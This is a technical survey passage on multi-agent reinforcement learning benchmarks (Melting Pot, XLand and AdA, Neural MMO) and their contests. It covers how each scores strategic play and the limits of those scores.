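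Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative players can exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because prosocial OPRE earned 16.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary OPRE, in the matching scenario with seven stag hunters, where cooperation is the right answer. Another possibility, which they raise for prosocial training in general, is that an agent given a shared reward has trouble learning which of its own actions earned it. Each method also had only one training run per substrate, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

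### What the first experiments found

V-MPO had the highest average score across the suite, followed by OPRE and A3C, mostly because V-MPO did better in competitive games. Prosocial training generally lowered the scores of the agents that used it but usually benefited the bots. Clean Up was an exception, as only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Every method failed at the kitchen games, in which players have to prepare dishes together, even in training.

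The scenarios filled with copies of one agent revealed a different weakness. In a game where players keep two linked chemical cycles running, OPRE's agents scored an average of 237.9 with their training partners and 165.7 in one scenario with bots, but 1.5 when copies of a single agent filled all the places. The agents had divided the work between them, so copies of any one agent could not do all of it.

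Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. They trained each method three times. ACB, an updated version of A3C, moved from last place to first, while V-MPO came second and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a new component in ACB that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale, which V-MPO had used from the start. The new scenarios and different computing setup may also have contributed. Because the ranking can change for such reasons, it is weak evidence about which algorithm produces better strategists, and they warn against reading their results as a definitive comparison.

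The exploiter was an unreliable upper limit. In one scenario of a team game about controlling a hill, the exploiter averaged −991.1, about the same as the random agent's −990.6, while V-MPO earned 627.8. The bots were so strong that an agent training only against them never started to learn, whereas self-play had given the other agents a gentler curriculum. A score of 1 therefore means only that an agent was the best of those tried on that scenario. In one version of rock-paper-scissors in the enlarged suite, an ACB exploiter did no better than random in all but the last-listed scenarios, but an OPRE exploiter trained to replace it did well. The ACB exploiter's failure came from the search and did not show that the bots were hard to beat.

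The lower limit of the scoring scale, set by a random agent, can also make results misleading. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents obstructed them.

### Contests and later use

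The Melting Pot Contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference opened the suite to outside teams and focused on games that mix cooperation and conflict. Its organisers reported that several entries beat the baselines. A year later, the Concordia Contest tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners. The agents interacted in writing, in situations such as negotiations and collective-action problems. The organisers reported that the entries were still far from cooperating reliably in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

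Other researchers have used Melting Pot's worlds without its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024) presents agents that learn a model of their world and communicate with each other. They did significantly better than a standard method based on PPO in four Melting Pot games. But the researchers trained and tested them on the same games with the same partners, left out the scenarios with bots, and gave all the players one shared reward. The result is evidence of better teamwork within a group, but not of how the agents would do with strangers.

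A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four of the suite's 37 games that are not zero-sum, selecting the three on which earlier models' scores varied least and the one on which they varied most. A test made up mostly of games on which models score alike could miss real differences between agents. Results from such a small selection are also hard to compare with an average over the full suite.

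### Co-players fixed in advance

Melting Pot meets more of the requirements for a strategic measure than any of the level generators. It scores agents in matches with other agents that react during play, and any laboratory can run the same public scenarios. But a policy trained for one substrate cannot play another, because players have different observations and actions in each. Researchers therefore use each algorithm to train new agents for every substrate, so the average scores rank training methods rather than individual agents.

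A high score can also mean different things in different games. In the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors from 2021, one scenario had a bot that always played rock. The exploiter won an average of 0.39 against it, OPRE won 0.07, and A3C and V-MPO were within 0.01 of zero. A player could beat the bot by noticing what it was collecting, so the low scores show that these agents did not adapt to an obvious habit. Choosing each move at random with equal probability would also have averaged zero against this bot, even though no opponent can exploit that strategy, so the scenario measures how well an agent reads its opponent, not how hard the agent is to beat.

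Every agent faces the same bots, which makes the scores comparable but also limits the test. In one scenario of Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both lose out, the bots cooperate until a player exploits them and are then aggressive for the rest of the match. Leibo and colleagues point out that the best plan is probably to cooperate until just before the end and then exploit the bots when they have no time left to retaliate. The same plan will work in every later match because the bots never learn from it. Only the rule against training on the test scenarios stops a developer from building such a plan into an agent.

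Leibo and colleagues expected the tests to improve as better agents became available to serve as bots. New bots would make old strategies less useful, but they would also make old scores harder to compare with new ones, as the move to the larger suite already had.

The exploiter does not remove this limit, because it searches for weaknesses in the bots rather than in the agent under test. Measuring the agent's exploitability would require freezing it and training a new opponent against it. An agent with the top score in every scenario could still lose to that opponent.

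## XLand: generated worlds, games and co-players

In 2021 DeepMind presented XLand, a three-dimensional simulated environment in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of the games. The rules of hide-and-seek, by contrast, were fixed, and people wrote those of each Melting Pot game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used XLand to train an agent to play unfamiliar games without further training on them.

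### The parts of a task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the co-players. The world is everything that exists when a match begins, including floors at several heights joined by ramps, movable objects in three colours and four shapes, and the players' starting positions. A match has up to three players, each carrying one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other "tags" an object or a player, which disappears for three seconds and returns where it started. A match lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes.

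The game gives every player a goal. Goals consist of simple statements about the world, each of which is true or false at any moment. The statements use four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. "I am holding the yellow sphere" is one statement, and the system has 212 in all. Several statements joined by "and" make an option, and several options joined by "or" make a goal. A player earns 1 for each time step in which at least one option is fully true, and 0 otherwise. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

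$$r_g(s) = \max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every statement in the option is true, and the maximum needs only one such option.

Players know their own goals but not those of their co-players. The agent's policy doesn't observe the reward, so it has to judge from the images it receives whether it has met its goal.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 statements, combined into goals of three options with three statements each, allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. The figure overstates how varied the games are, because it counts two games as different even if one only swaps yellow for purple, a change the team expects to have a negligible effect on difficulty.

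### Two games written as goals

In XLand's version of hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Exactly one of these goals is met at any moment, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. This version has none of the teams, preparation time or lockable boxes of OpenAI's game.

In XRPS, a game based on rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same goal with three options, one for each colour of sphere. Purple counters yellow, black counters purple, and yellow counters black. A player earns nothing for holding a sphere if the opponent holds one of the same colour or of the colour that counters it. The table gives the reward for each time step.

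| The player holds | Opponent holds yellow | Opponent holds purple | Opponent holds black | Opponent holds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Purple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike in the ordinary game, a player has to find a sphere, pick it up and keep it, and can see what the opponent is carrying before choosing. The best choice can also change several times in a match.

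Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by listing every combination of true and false statements. Of the combinations in which at least one player earns a reward, competitiveness is the share in which not every player does. Hide-and-seek and XRPS both score 1, the maximum. But in XRPS neither player earns anything when both are empty-handed, so their total reward varies and the game isn't zero-sum. The guarantees that come with exploitability and equilibrium in zero-sum games therefore don't apply to every game that scores 1.

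A game can also score as competitive when its players have no reason to compete. Suppose one player's goal is to hold a yellow sphere and the other's is to be near a yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations of goals met and unmet, three reward at least one player, and two of these reward only one. The game's competitiveness is therefore 2/3, yet both players can earn the full reward together and neither gains by getting in the other's way. The measure depends on how often rewards coincide if every combination is equally likely, and doesn't account for whether the players benefit from opposing each other.

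### Choosing tasks for the agent

XLand uses a method called dynamic task generation to filter its randomly generated tasks for suitable difficulty. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each attempt a proposed task ten times. The agent trains on the task only if the agent seldom gets a very high score, the agent usually beats the control policy by some margin, and the control policy does badly.

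The example below applies illustrative thresholds from Stooke and colleagues to invented scores. The control policy must average less than 5, and the agent must beat it by more than 2 in all ten attempts without scoring above 450 in any of them.

| Proposed task | Control policy's average | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand near a sphere that is in plain view | 60 | 700 to 850 | Rejected as too easy |
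| Carry a cube up two ramps | 0 | 40 to 310 | Accepted |
| Take a sphere from a skilled co-player | 0 | 0 in three attempts, about 200 in seven | Rejected as too hard |
| Reach a floor that has no ramp | 0 | 0 every time | Rejected as too hard |

PAIRED compares the agent with a stronger rival to find out what it could still learn. XLand compares it with a policy with no learned skill, which takes far less compute but can't distinguish an impossible task from one that a better agent would solve. Like POET's minimal criterion, XLand's filter removes tasks that the agent fails completely.

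The thresholds change during training. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and checked every 100 million steps whether one agent was clearly outperforming another. If so, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network and thresholds, with random changes to some settings. From the third generation onwards, the tasks that passed the filter became more competitive, offered fewer options and had stronger co-players, although the researchers had not designed the system to favour any of these.

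### Five generations

Training ran through five generations. For its first 4 billion steps, each new population learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the co-players, which at the start of the first generation were only an idle policy and one that acted at random. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, these agents never trained against current copies of themselves.

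In the first two generations, agents earned reward for meeting a goal, then for undoing what they had just done, then for meeting the goal again. An agent can't see its reward, so under the ordinary rules, moving anything might lose it a reward it is already getting. Rewarding every change removes that risk and encourages the agent to explore. From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward.

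Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which mattered. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the full method earned at least some reward on 84% of held-out tasks. Removing either the task filter or the do-and-undo reward made results significantly worse, and with both removed the agent learned nothing useful. For later training, they measured the score at the 10th percentile of tasks, which shows how well an agent does on its hardest games. Replacing the evolving population with eight separate agents cut the best agent's score by about 20%. Replacing the goal-attentive network as well cut it by roughly another 30%. This network estimates how much reward each option would bring and shifts its attention to an option with a higher estimate than the current plan. Removing the task filter alone lowered the score by about 65%, the largest drop.

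In another comparison, the fourth generation continued training while the fifth started afresh with a teacher. The fifth did better for the same amount of training, so starting afresh and imitating a teacher helped more than further practice. The plots show the range between the best and worst agent in a population. Agents in an evolving population copy one another, so this range probably understates how much separate runs would differ.

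### Dividing by the best known mixture

A score of 200 may be excellent in one XLand game and poor in another. An average over games would give the most weight to those with large rewards, and the worst score would be uninformative because some of the generated tasks are impossible. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of the best score anyone could get on that task.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of agents available at some point in training. The performance of an agent $\pi$ on a goal $g$ is its average return $R$ over many worlds, against whichever co-players and co-player goals reduce it most:

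$$\text{perf}(\pi\mid g,\Pi) = \min_{\text{co-players, their goals}}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\,[R]$$

The divisor is the highest performance that any mixture of the available agents can reach:

$$\text{norm}(g\mid\Pi) = \max_{\pi}\ \text{perf}(\pi\mid g,\Pi)$$

The normalised score is performance divided by the value of a Nash equilibrium between a player trying to score high and co-players trying to prevent it. The divisor is an equilibrium value because the minimum and the maximum that define it both range over mixtures.

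In an invented example, two agents, A and B, play for the same goal against two kinds of co-player, one that guards the goal and one that chases the agent.

| Agent | Against the guard | Against the chaser | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| C (trained later) | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Before C exists, the best mixture is half A and half B. It guarantees 200, so A's normalised score is 100/200, or 0.5. Adding C raises the best guaranteed result to 400, so A's score falls to 100/400, or 0.25, even though A plays exactly as before. If C also becomes a co-player, A may do worse against C than against the chaser, which could lower its score further.

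Taking the minimum over co-players resembles searching for a best response, but it covers only existing agents, and nobody trains a new opponent to beat A. A's normalised score therefore measures its standing within one particular collection of agents, and another laboratory with a different collection would get a different score for the same agent.

### Scores from the 0th to the 50th percentile

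Stooke and colleagues sort each agent's normalised scores on all the games from lowest to highest and keep the values at percentiles 0 to 50, which makes 51 numbers. The first is the agent's score on its worst game and the last is its median score. The percentile at which the scores rise above zero shows the share of games on which the agent scores nothing.

One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more. In an invented example, agent P scores 0.3 on every game, Q scores 1 on 60% of games and 0 on the rest, and R scores 1 on 45% and 0 on the rest.

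| Agent | Average | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, P is better than R, although R has the higher average, and P and Q can't be ranked. The measure excludes scores above the median because the aim was an agent that rarely fails, so an agent that excels at fewer than half the games gets no credit for it. Anyone interested in peak strength at a few hard strategic games would need those excluded scores.

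De Jong and Pollack's dominance is similar but compares solutions test by test. XLand's percentiles don't show which games the scores came from. Two agents that each fail completely at a different tenth of the games and do equally well on the rest have identical percentiles, even if one fails at hide-and-seek and the other at fetching cubes.

Stooke and colleagues calculated the measure on a validation set and a separate test set. On the validation set, the best agent of each generation joined the co-players and was included when calculating the divisor. In the later generations, the researchers used these changing scores to choose which agents in the population to copy. They published results from the test set, whose tasks and co-players stayed the same throughout, so its scores are comparable across generations. An agent can score above 1 on the test set by doing better than the earlier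 agents used to calculate the divisor.

### The test tasks

The test set has 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player does nothing and one acts at random. The other five are agents trained earlier in the project, some of them only on simpler kinds of games.

Many of the worlds came from a procedure like the minimal criterion coevolution that inspired POET. A single agent learned to find a yellow object while a program kept altering the worlds, and a new world survived if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. The games have two or three players, and Stooke and colleagues spread them evenly over levels of competitiveness. Random sampling would have produced almost no fully competitive games, so a search program edited the goals until each game reached its intended level. During training,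 the system rejected any game that matched a test game, even with the colours swapped.

They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, since the skill a generated task requires is hard to identify. These include hide-and-seek, a version of capture the flag, king of the hill, keeping a ball from rolling down a slope, and XRPS against a co-player that always goes for the same colour.

### What the agent achieved

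In the table below, participation is the share of test tasks on which the agent earns any reward. The scores are relative to the earlier agents in the test set.

| Measure | End of generation 2 | End of generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The 10th percentile rose far more than the other figures, as one would hope from a method that selects against failure. The median of 112% means the agent did somewhat better than the best mixture of its predecessors, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play or how it would have done against people. On the hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 out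 of 900.

The agent did best, relative to its predecessors, on the most competitive games. This could reflect strategic skill, but it could equally mean that the predecessors were poor at such games, which would make the score's divisor small and the score large.

The most direct evidence about play against opponents comes from copies of the last agent, saved at 13 points during its training. Stooke and colleagues matched every copy with every other in hide-and-seek, over 1,000 worlds for each pairing. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, with little sign of the cycling or forgetting that can occur in self-play. Training had not included hide-and-seek, and the copies had never trained against each other. But all 13 come from one line of training, so they share any weaknesses it left. Matches against agents trained elsewhere, or against an opponent trained to beat the final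 copy, would have been stronger evidence.

In a version of Chicken built from XLand goals, the agent became more cooperative with a copy of itself as training went on, and it dominated its early copies. In another test, two players could avoid getting in each other's way by choosing different spheres. Later copies did so more often, although on average this didn't raise their reward. The agent may have learned in other games to avoid conflict and kept doing so whether or not it helped.

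### What it could not do

The agent earned no reward on about 5% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined these tasks and concluded that they were impossible, and so that the agent earned some reward on every task a human could solve. One was impossible because of an error in the physics simulation. The others required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or to put a co-player on a particular floor.

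Whether such a goal is impossible depends on the co-player. One of the hand-written tasks asks the agent to lead another player, whose policy is to follow the agent, onto a coloured floor. The agent failed. It can't see the co-player's goal, so it needed to test how the co-player would behave, and it didn't. After 30 minutes of training on this task alone, it succeeded consistently. The excluded 5% of tasks may well be unsolvable with the seven co-players in the test set, but they are also the tasks that depend most on influencing another player.

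The agent got no reward on six of the 42 hand-written tasks. Three required moving another player, and the other three required reaching something indirectly, for example by building a ramp. However, Stooke and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent threw objects around, one landed against a ledge, and the agent froze it there and walked up. DeepMind says that behaviours like this often look accidental, though they occur consistently.

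In XRPS, one co-player always went for the yellow sphere. The fifth-generation agent stole that sphere and kept it, which earns a reward, but it didn't look for the purple sphere. Holding purple, which counters yellow, was the easier response. The fourth-generation agent took spheres more or less at random. As in Melting Pot, the agents made little use of an opponent's obvious habit.

Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for 100 million more steps, about half an hour, on each of a selection of hand-written tasks. Its average reward rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. New agents given the same half-hour of training reached 9%, and earned nothing on most tasks. General practice in XLand gave the agent a much better starting point for learning a game, which is a stronger result than its play on those tasks before the extra training.

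### AdA: learning within a few attempts

Two years later, another DeepMind team studied fast learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA (Adaptive Agent), which learns during the test itself. Its neural network stays fixed, but the contents of its memory change and carry over between several attempts at the same task. Training on tasks with one to six attempts teaches the network to use the early ones to find out how the task works.

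To make this necessary, the team added "production rules" to XLand, each with a condition and a result. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide the rules from the player partly or completely, and some combinations destroy an object the player needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets.

The team divided AdA's score on its last attempt by the score AdA reached after additional training on the test tasks. The 2021 work based its divisor on a mixture of other agents instead, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out single-player tasks.

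AdA and a group of human players attempted 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both median scores rose with more attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the humans'. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object to move another, a kind of tool use that is very rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because those tasks demand precise control.

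The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also plotted the results with the human and AdA scores each divided by their own maximum. This removes the effect of lag on the overall level, but also any information about who played better. The comparison supports the claim that AdA improves over roughly as many attempts as people do. It doesn't test strategy, since these 30 tasks have no other players.

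The AdA team also compared random task sampling with two other ways of choosing training tasks, an extended version of XLand's filter and Prioritized Level Replay, adapted to score tasks by estimates of regret. Both clearly beat random sampling, and Prioritized Level Replay did better than the filter, especially when the agent had many attempts. The team used a single training run for each method because they had seen little variation between runs. The comparison doesn't show whether the scores tracked regret, and Rutherford and colleagues later questioned whether such estimates do.

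Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. A large network could evidently overfit even to a pool of hundreds of millions of tasks.

A separate agent trained on one-player tasks and on two-player tasks with a shared goal. During a test, it often learned to divide the work, with one player passing objects over a wall to the other. Pairs of identical AdA agents did far better than AdA with a partner that acted at random, so the second player did contribute. But identical partners have the same habits, and the test, unlike Melting Pot's scenarios, did not include a competent stranger.

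XLand began with games that ranged from full cooperation to full competition, but AdA's training dropped the competitive games. AdA's main results are about discovering hidden rules quickly, a skill that a good strategist also needs, but the rules in XLand don't change in response to an agent discovering them.

### Outside DeepMind, and after XLand

DeepMind published papers and videos about XLand but did not release the environment. Other researchers could not run their own agents on the 11,746 test tasks or recompute the percentiles, so the measure has only been applied to DeepMind's agents. The nearest open substitute is XLand-MiniGrid, which appeared in 2023. It keeps AdA's combination of goals and production rules but uses a flat grid, simple enough for one graphics processor to run thousands of worlds at once. Other laboratories can use it to study quick adaptation on a shared set of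 tasks. Its worlds contain a single agent, so it lacks generated co-players, the part of XLand closest to a test of strategy.

DeepMind later generated worlds with a neural network instead of assembling tiles and running a conventional physics engine. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces an explorable world image by image from a written description. SIMA 2, an agent built on the Gemini language model and announced that November, follows instructions in commercial video games. DeepMind also placed it in worlds made by Genie 3 to test how it handled places that no designer had built.

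Genie 3's worlds can look far more varied than XLand's, but agents are harder to score in them. XLand's program tracks the position of every sphere and can check at each time step whether a goal is met. Genie 3 produces images with no underlying list of objects, so a person or another model has to judge from the images whether the agent followed its instructions. The instructions are requests such as "go to the tree" or "pick up the axe", and no opponent tries to stop the agent.

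## Neural MMO: many agents competing in one large world

Unlike XLand, Neural MMO is free for anyone to use, and it usually puts 128 agents in one world. It is named after massively multiplayer online games, or MMOs, in which many people share a lasting world where they gather resources, fight and trade. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version as a small imitation of the arms race for limited resources that many people believe led to complex life.

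### Food, water and combat

In the first version, a program generates a random map of square tiles, and agents enter at its edges. At each time step an agent can move one tile and make one attack. It starts with 10 points of health, 32 units of food and 32 of water, and uses one unit of food and one of water per step. It loses one point of health per step if either has run out, or two if both have, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps.

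Water is unlimited, but a forest tile provides only five units of food before it is bare, and it then has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step. Regrowth takes 40 steps on average, so a tile supplies at most about one unit of food every eight steps. An agent eats one unit per step, so it needs at least eight forest tiles, and 128 agents need more than 1,000. An agent alone on the map survives easily, but in a crowd it has to reach food before the others do or take it from them.

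| Attack | Range in tiles | Damage | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 | 10 | Kills an agent with 10 health at once |
| Ranged | Up to 2 | 2 | None |
| Mage | Up to 3 | 1 | Freezes the target for two steps |

Agents were rewarded only for survival, receiving 1 for each step they stayed alive. Each point of damage transferred one unit of food and one of water to the attacker. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made the melee attack too strong, so that whoever struck first would win, and the agents learned to keep their distance.

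*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes skills that improve with use, so the more an agent fights, the more accurate it becomes and the more damage it does. Later versions added computer-controlled characters that carry equipment, and then added tools, ammunition and a market where agents trade with one another.

### Larger populations and merged servers

The 2019 experiments divided agents into populations, each with its own neural network that all its members shared and that learned separately from the others. On a single fixed map, agents covered more ground when there were more of them, because those that spread out met less competition. With more populations, each tended to settle in its own part of the map. Suarez and colleagues explain that agents can't out-compete others with the same network, so each population looks for an area that can feed all its members.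 On random maps, however, populations of every size explored well, and the differences between them appeared only when they met.

It was harder to tell which agents were better, because average lifetime, an obvious score, also depends on how crowded the world is and how capable the neighbours are.

Suarez and colleagues compared agents trained in different worlds by borrowing a practice from commercial MMOs, whose operators sometimes merge the players of two servers into one. They trained four groups, with one, two, four and eight populations of up to 16 agents each, then put agents from two groups into the same worlds and judged the group that lived longer to be better. The group trained with more populations won every time, including in tests with fewer agents than it had trained with.

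This is a form of cross-play, because the groups had never met in training. The result doesn't show which feature of the larger worlds helped, since they had both more agents and more separately trained networks. Agents in the smallest group had only met copies of themselves, so they may have lost because strangers were new to them, not because they had practised in less crowded worlds. The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because Suarez and colleagues kept the total data in each training update constant, so each network in the larger groups learned from less data per update.

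The Neural MMO paper also concludes that competition magnifies a curriculum but does not create one. Adding agents to a world that offers few things to do won't produce varied behaviour.

### Bots that do worse because they are better

*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) gives a clear example of how misleading lifetime can be. Suarez, Du and colleagues wrote two bots, programs with fixed rules. The foraging bot searches for food and water. The combat bot uses the same search but also attacks agents that look weaker and flees from stronger ones. Each bot played among copies of itself. The achievement score adds up points for milestones, such as getting a first piece of armour.

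| Bot | Lifetime, small map | Achievement, small map | Lifetime, large map | Achievement, large map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 252 | 7.56 | 3,224 | 28.97 |
| Combat | 77 | 3.45 | 426 | 10.75 |

The combat bot can do everything the foraging bot can and more, but it scores lower on all four measures because its neighbours are dangerous. In tournaments where different policies share a world, the combat bot does better, with a rating of 1,500 against the foraging bot's 900. A difference of 100 points on this scale means the stronger policy wins 95% of the time.

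Lifetime is also a misleading measure during training, because it rises while agents learn to forage and then falls as they learn to fight, even though they are still improving. On unseen maps, agents trained on 16,384 random maps lived for an average of 53 steps, against 62 for agents trained on 32 maps, but the first group defeated characters for equipment three times as often. Suarez and colleagues list the lack of an absolute measure among the platform's limitations. They therefore used tournaments, but warned that these might not work in every setting.

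### The two contests of 2022

Two AI conferences, IJCAI and then NeurIPS, hosted Neural MMO contests in 2022. Both contests used random maps of 128 by 128 tiles and 128 agents in 16 teams of eight. Each entrant submitted a policy that controlled a whole team. In one track the opponents were the organisers' own teams, and in the other they were other entrants' teams.

In the IJCAI contest, a match lasted 1,024 steps, and teams scored points on four tasks. Only the hardest level reached on each task counted, and the maximum score was 84.

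| Task | 4 points | 10 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 32 metres | 64 metres | 127 metres |
| Forage | Skill level 20 | Skill level 35 | Skill level 50 |
| Get equipment | Level 1 | Level 10 | Level 20 |
| Defeat other agents | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Only one team member had to complete a task for the team to get credit, which encouraged teams to divide the work. In the first track, each entry played ten matches against 15 built-in teams in each of three stages. The opponents were scripted bots in the first stage, trained agents acting independently in the second, and trained agents acting as a team in the third. A policy no better than its opponents would win about one match in 16.

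Chen, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, counted 1,679 submissions. Forty-eight teams passed the first stage, 20 won at least some matches in the second, and six were convincingly better than the best built-in team. Some teams did well in the first two stages but worse against other entrants, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The top five entries ranged from hand-written rules to fully trained policies. Hand-written rules were quicker to get working but improved less against strong opponents. The winner, passerby, explored much less when its opponents were strong.

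The task scores had a weakness. The best entries completed all the tasks, and the top five finished so close together that their scores barely distinguished them. For NeurIPS, the organisers made survival and combat the whole score. Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, describe the new rule. A team earned 0.5 points for each agent it defeated, plus points for how long its last member survived compared with other teams:

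| Survival rank | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th and 8th | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 each | 0 |

In this contest, a team that defeated five agents and survived longest scored 12.5. From step 240, fog closed in from the edges of the map and forced the remaining teams together. The contest received 1,651 submissions. In the first stage, 22 entrants won all ten matches against scripted teams. In the second stage, only three did so against trained teams, which Liu and colleagues call "reckless", "ruthless" and "coward" for their styles of play.

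First place was worth as much as 20 defeats, and most entrants avoided fights to survive. The winner, realikun, sought fights instead. Liu and colleagues argue that cautious teams were at a disadvantage once fighting became unavoidable, whereas an aggressive team could become strong enough to defeat the rest and survive to the end. The other two entrants in the top three used different strategies. doublez rarely fought powerful computer-controlled characters, while passerby gained more points from combat but took more damage and survived less often.

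If this explanation is right, realikun owed part of its success to its rivals' caution, and more aggressive rivals might have changed the result. But realikun also came first in both stages against the built-in teams, two of which were aggressive, so it was probably a strong policy as well as one suited to its rivals.

### The 2023 contest on new tasks, maps and opponents

Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Neural MMO 2.0* that survival was too broad a goal, because it favoured a few dominant strategies and even the best entries ignored some of the game's systems. The new version therefore lets researchers assign each agent its own task, written as a short program that checks a condition, such as whether the agent has reached a place or owns an item. A language model converts the program's text into a list of numbers, which the agent's network receives as a description of its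 task.

The contest at NeurIPS 2023 tested agents on 63 tasks, mostly hard ones. The standard training set had 1,297 tasks, and the two sets overlapped by 2.1%, or 22.3% if tasks of the same type with different details count as the same. Training could use at most the equivalent of eight hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two rounds. In the preliminary round, copies of one entry controlled all 128 agents. In the final, nine entries each controlled 14 agents in the same world, and an untrained policy controlled the other two. The final used 256 new maps and 1,800 matches. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

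| Entry | Among its own copies | Among other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% |

Every entry did better among other entries than among its own copies, and the two best entries gained the most. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents make tasks harder to complete, so a strong policy holds itself back when it controls every agent. The combat bot had the same problem in 2021. But the maps also differed between the rounds, so the different opponents may not explain the whole gain.

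The organisers declared Takeru and Yao Feng joint winners after further matches. This was reasonable, since the gap between them in the final was only 0.33 percentage points. Each entry made 25,200 attempts at tasks, so the standard error of the gap would be about 0.39 points even if all the attempts were independent. Agents in the same match affect one another, which probably makes the true error larger.

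Both winners relied mostly on careful engineering. Takeru put the network's inputs on a common scale, trained on 1,280 maps, and rewarded agents for causing varied events, such as trades and damage. Yao Feng added memory to the network, trained on 1,024 maps, and gave extra rewards for health, skill, defence, damage dealt and gold. Both disabled the actions for giving away items and gold.

The organisers also retrained the top five entries from scratch. Four reached their original rank, but Mori fell slightly short. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Mori's developer suggests searching for lucky seeds as a practical way to raise a score, but acknowledges that this does not improve the method. Mori finished only about half a point ahead of Jimyhzhu, so the order of fourth and fifth place could easily reflect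 luck in training.

The new tasks may also have tested a narrower range of abilities than their variety suggests. Ranking the 86 submissions by average lifespan gave almost the same order as ranking them by completed tasks (correlation 0.91). An agent has to stay alive to complete almost any task, so the contest may still have rewarded mainly survival.

### What a rank among entrants shows

Both 2022 contests rated entrants with TrueSkill, which estimates one number per policy from the order in which teams finish their matches. Chen and colleagues rejected average scores because a policy can collect points from weak opponents and still lose to strong ones. Each entry played about 1,000 matches against randomly chosen rivals, so no single map or opponent had much effect on its rating. A high rank is good evidence that a policy can beat many different opponents when both the opponents and the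 maps are new to it.

A team's rank still depends on which other teams entered. In the NeurIPS 2022 version of the game, melee attacks have an advantage over ranged ones, ranged over mage, and mage over melee. Suppose, as a simplification, that a team wins 70% of its meetings with teams whose style is weak against its own, and half of its meetings with teams that share its style. The table gives each team's average win rate against three sets of 15 rivals.

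| Team's style | Field with 9 ranged, 3 melee, 3 mage | Field with 5 of each | Field with 9 mage, 3 melee, 3 ranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| Ranged | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Mage | 42% | 50% | 50% |

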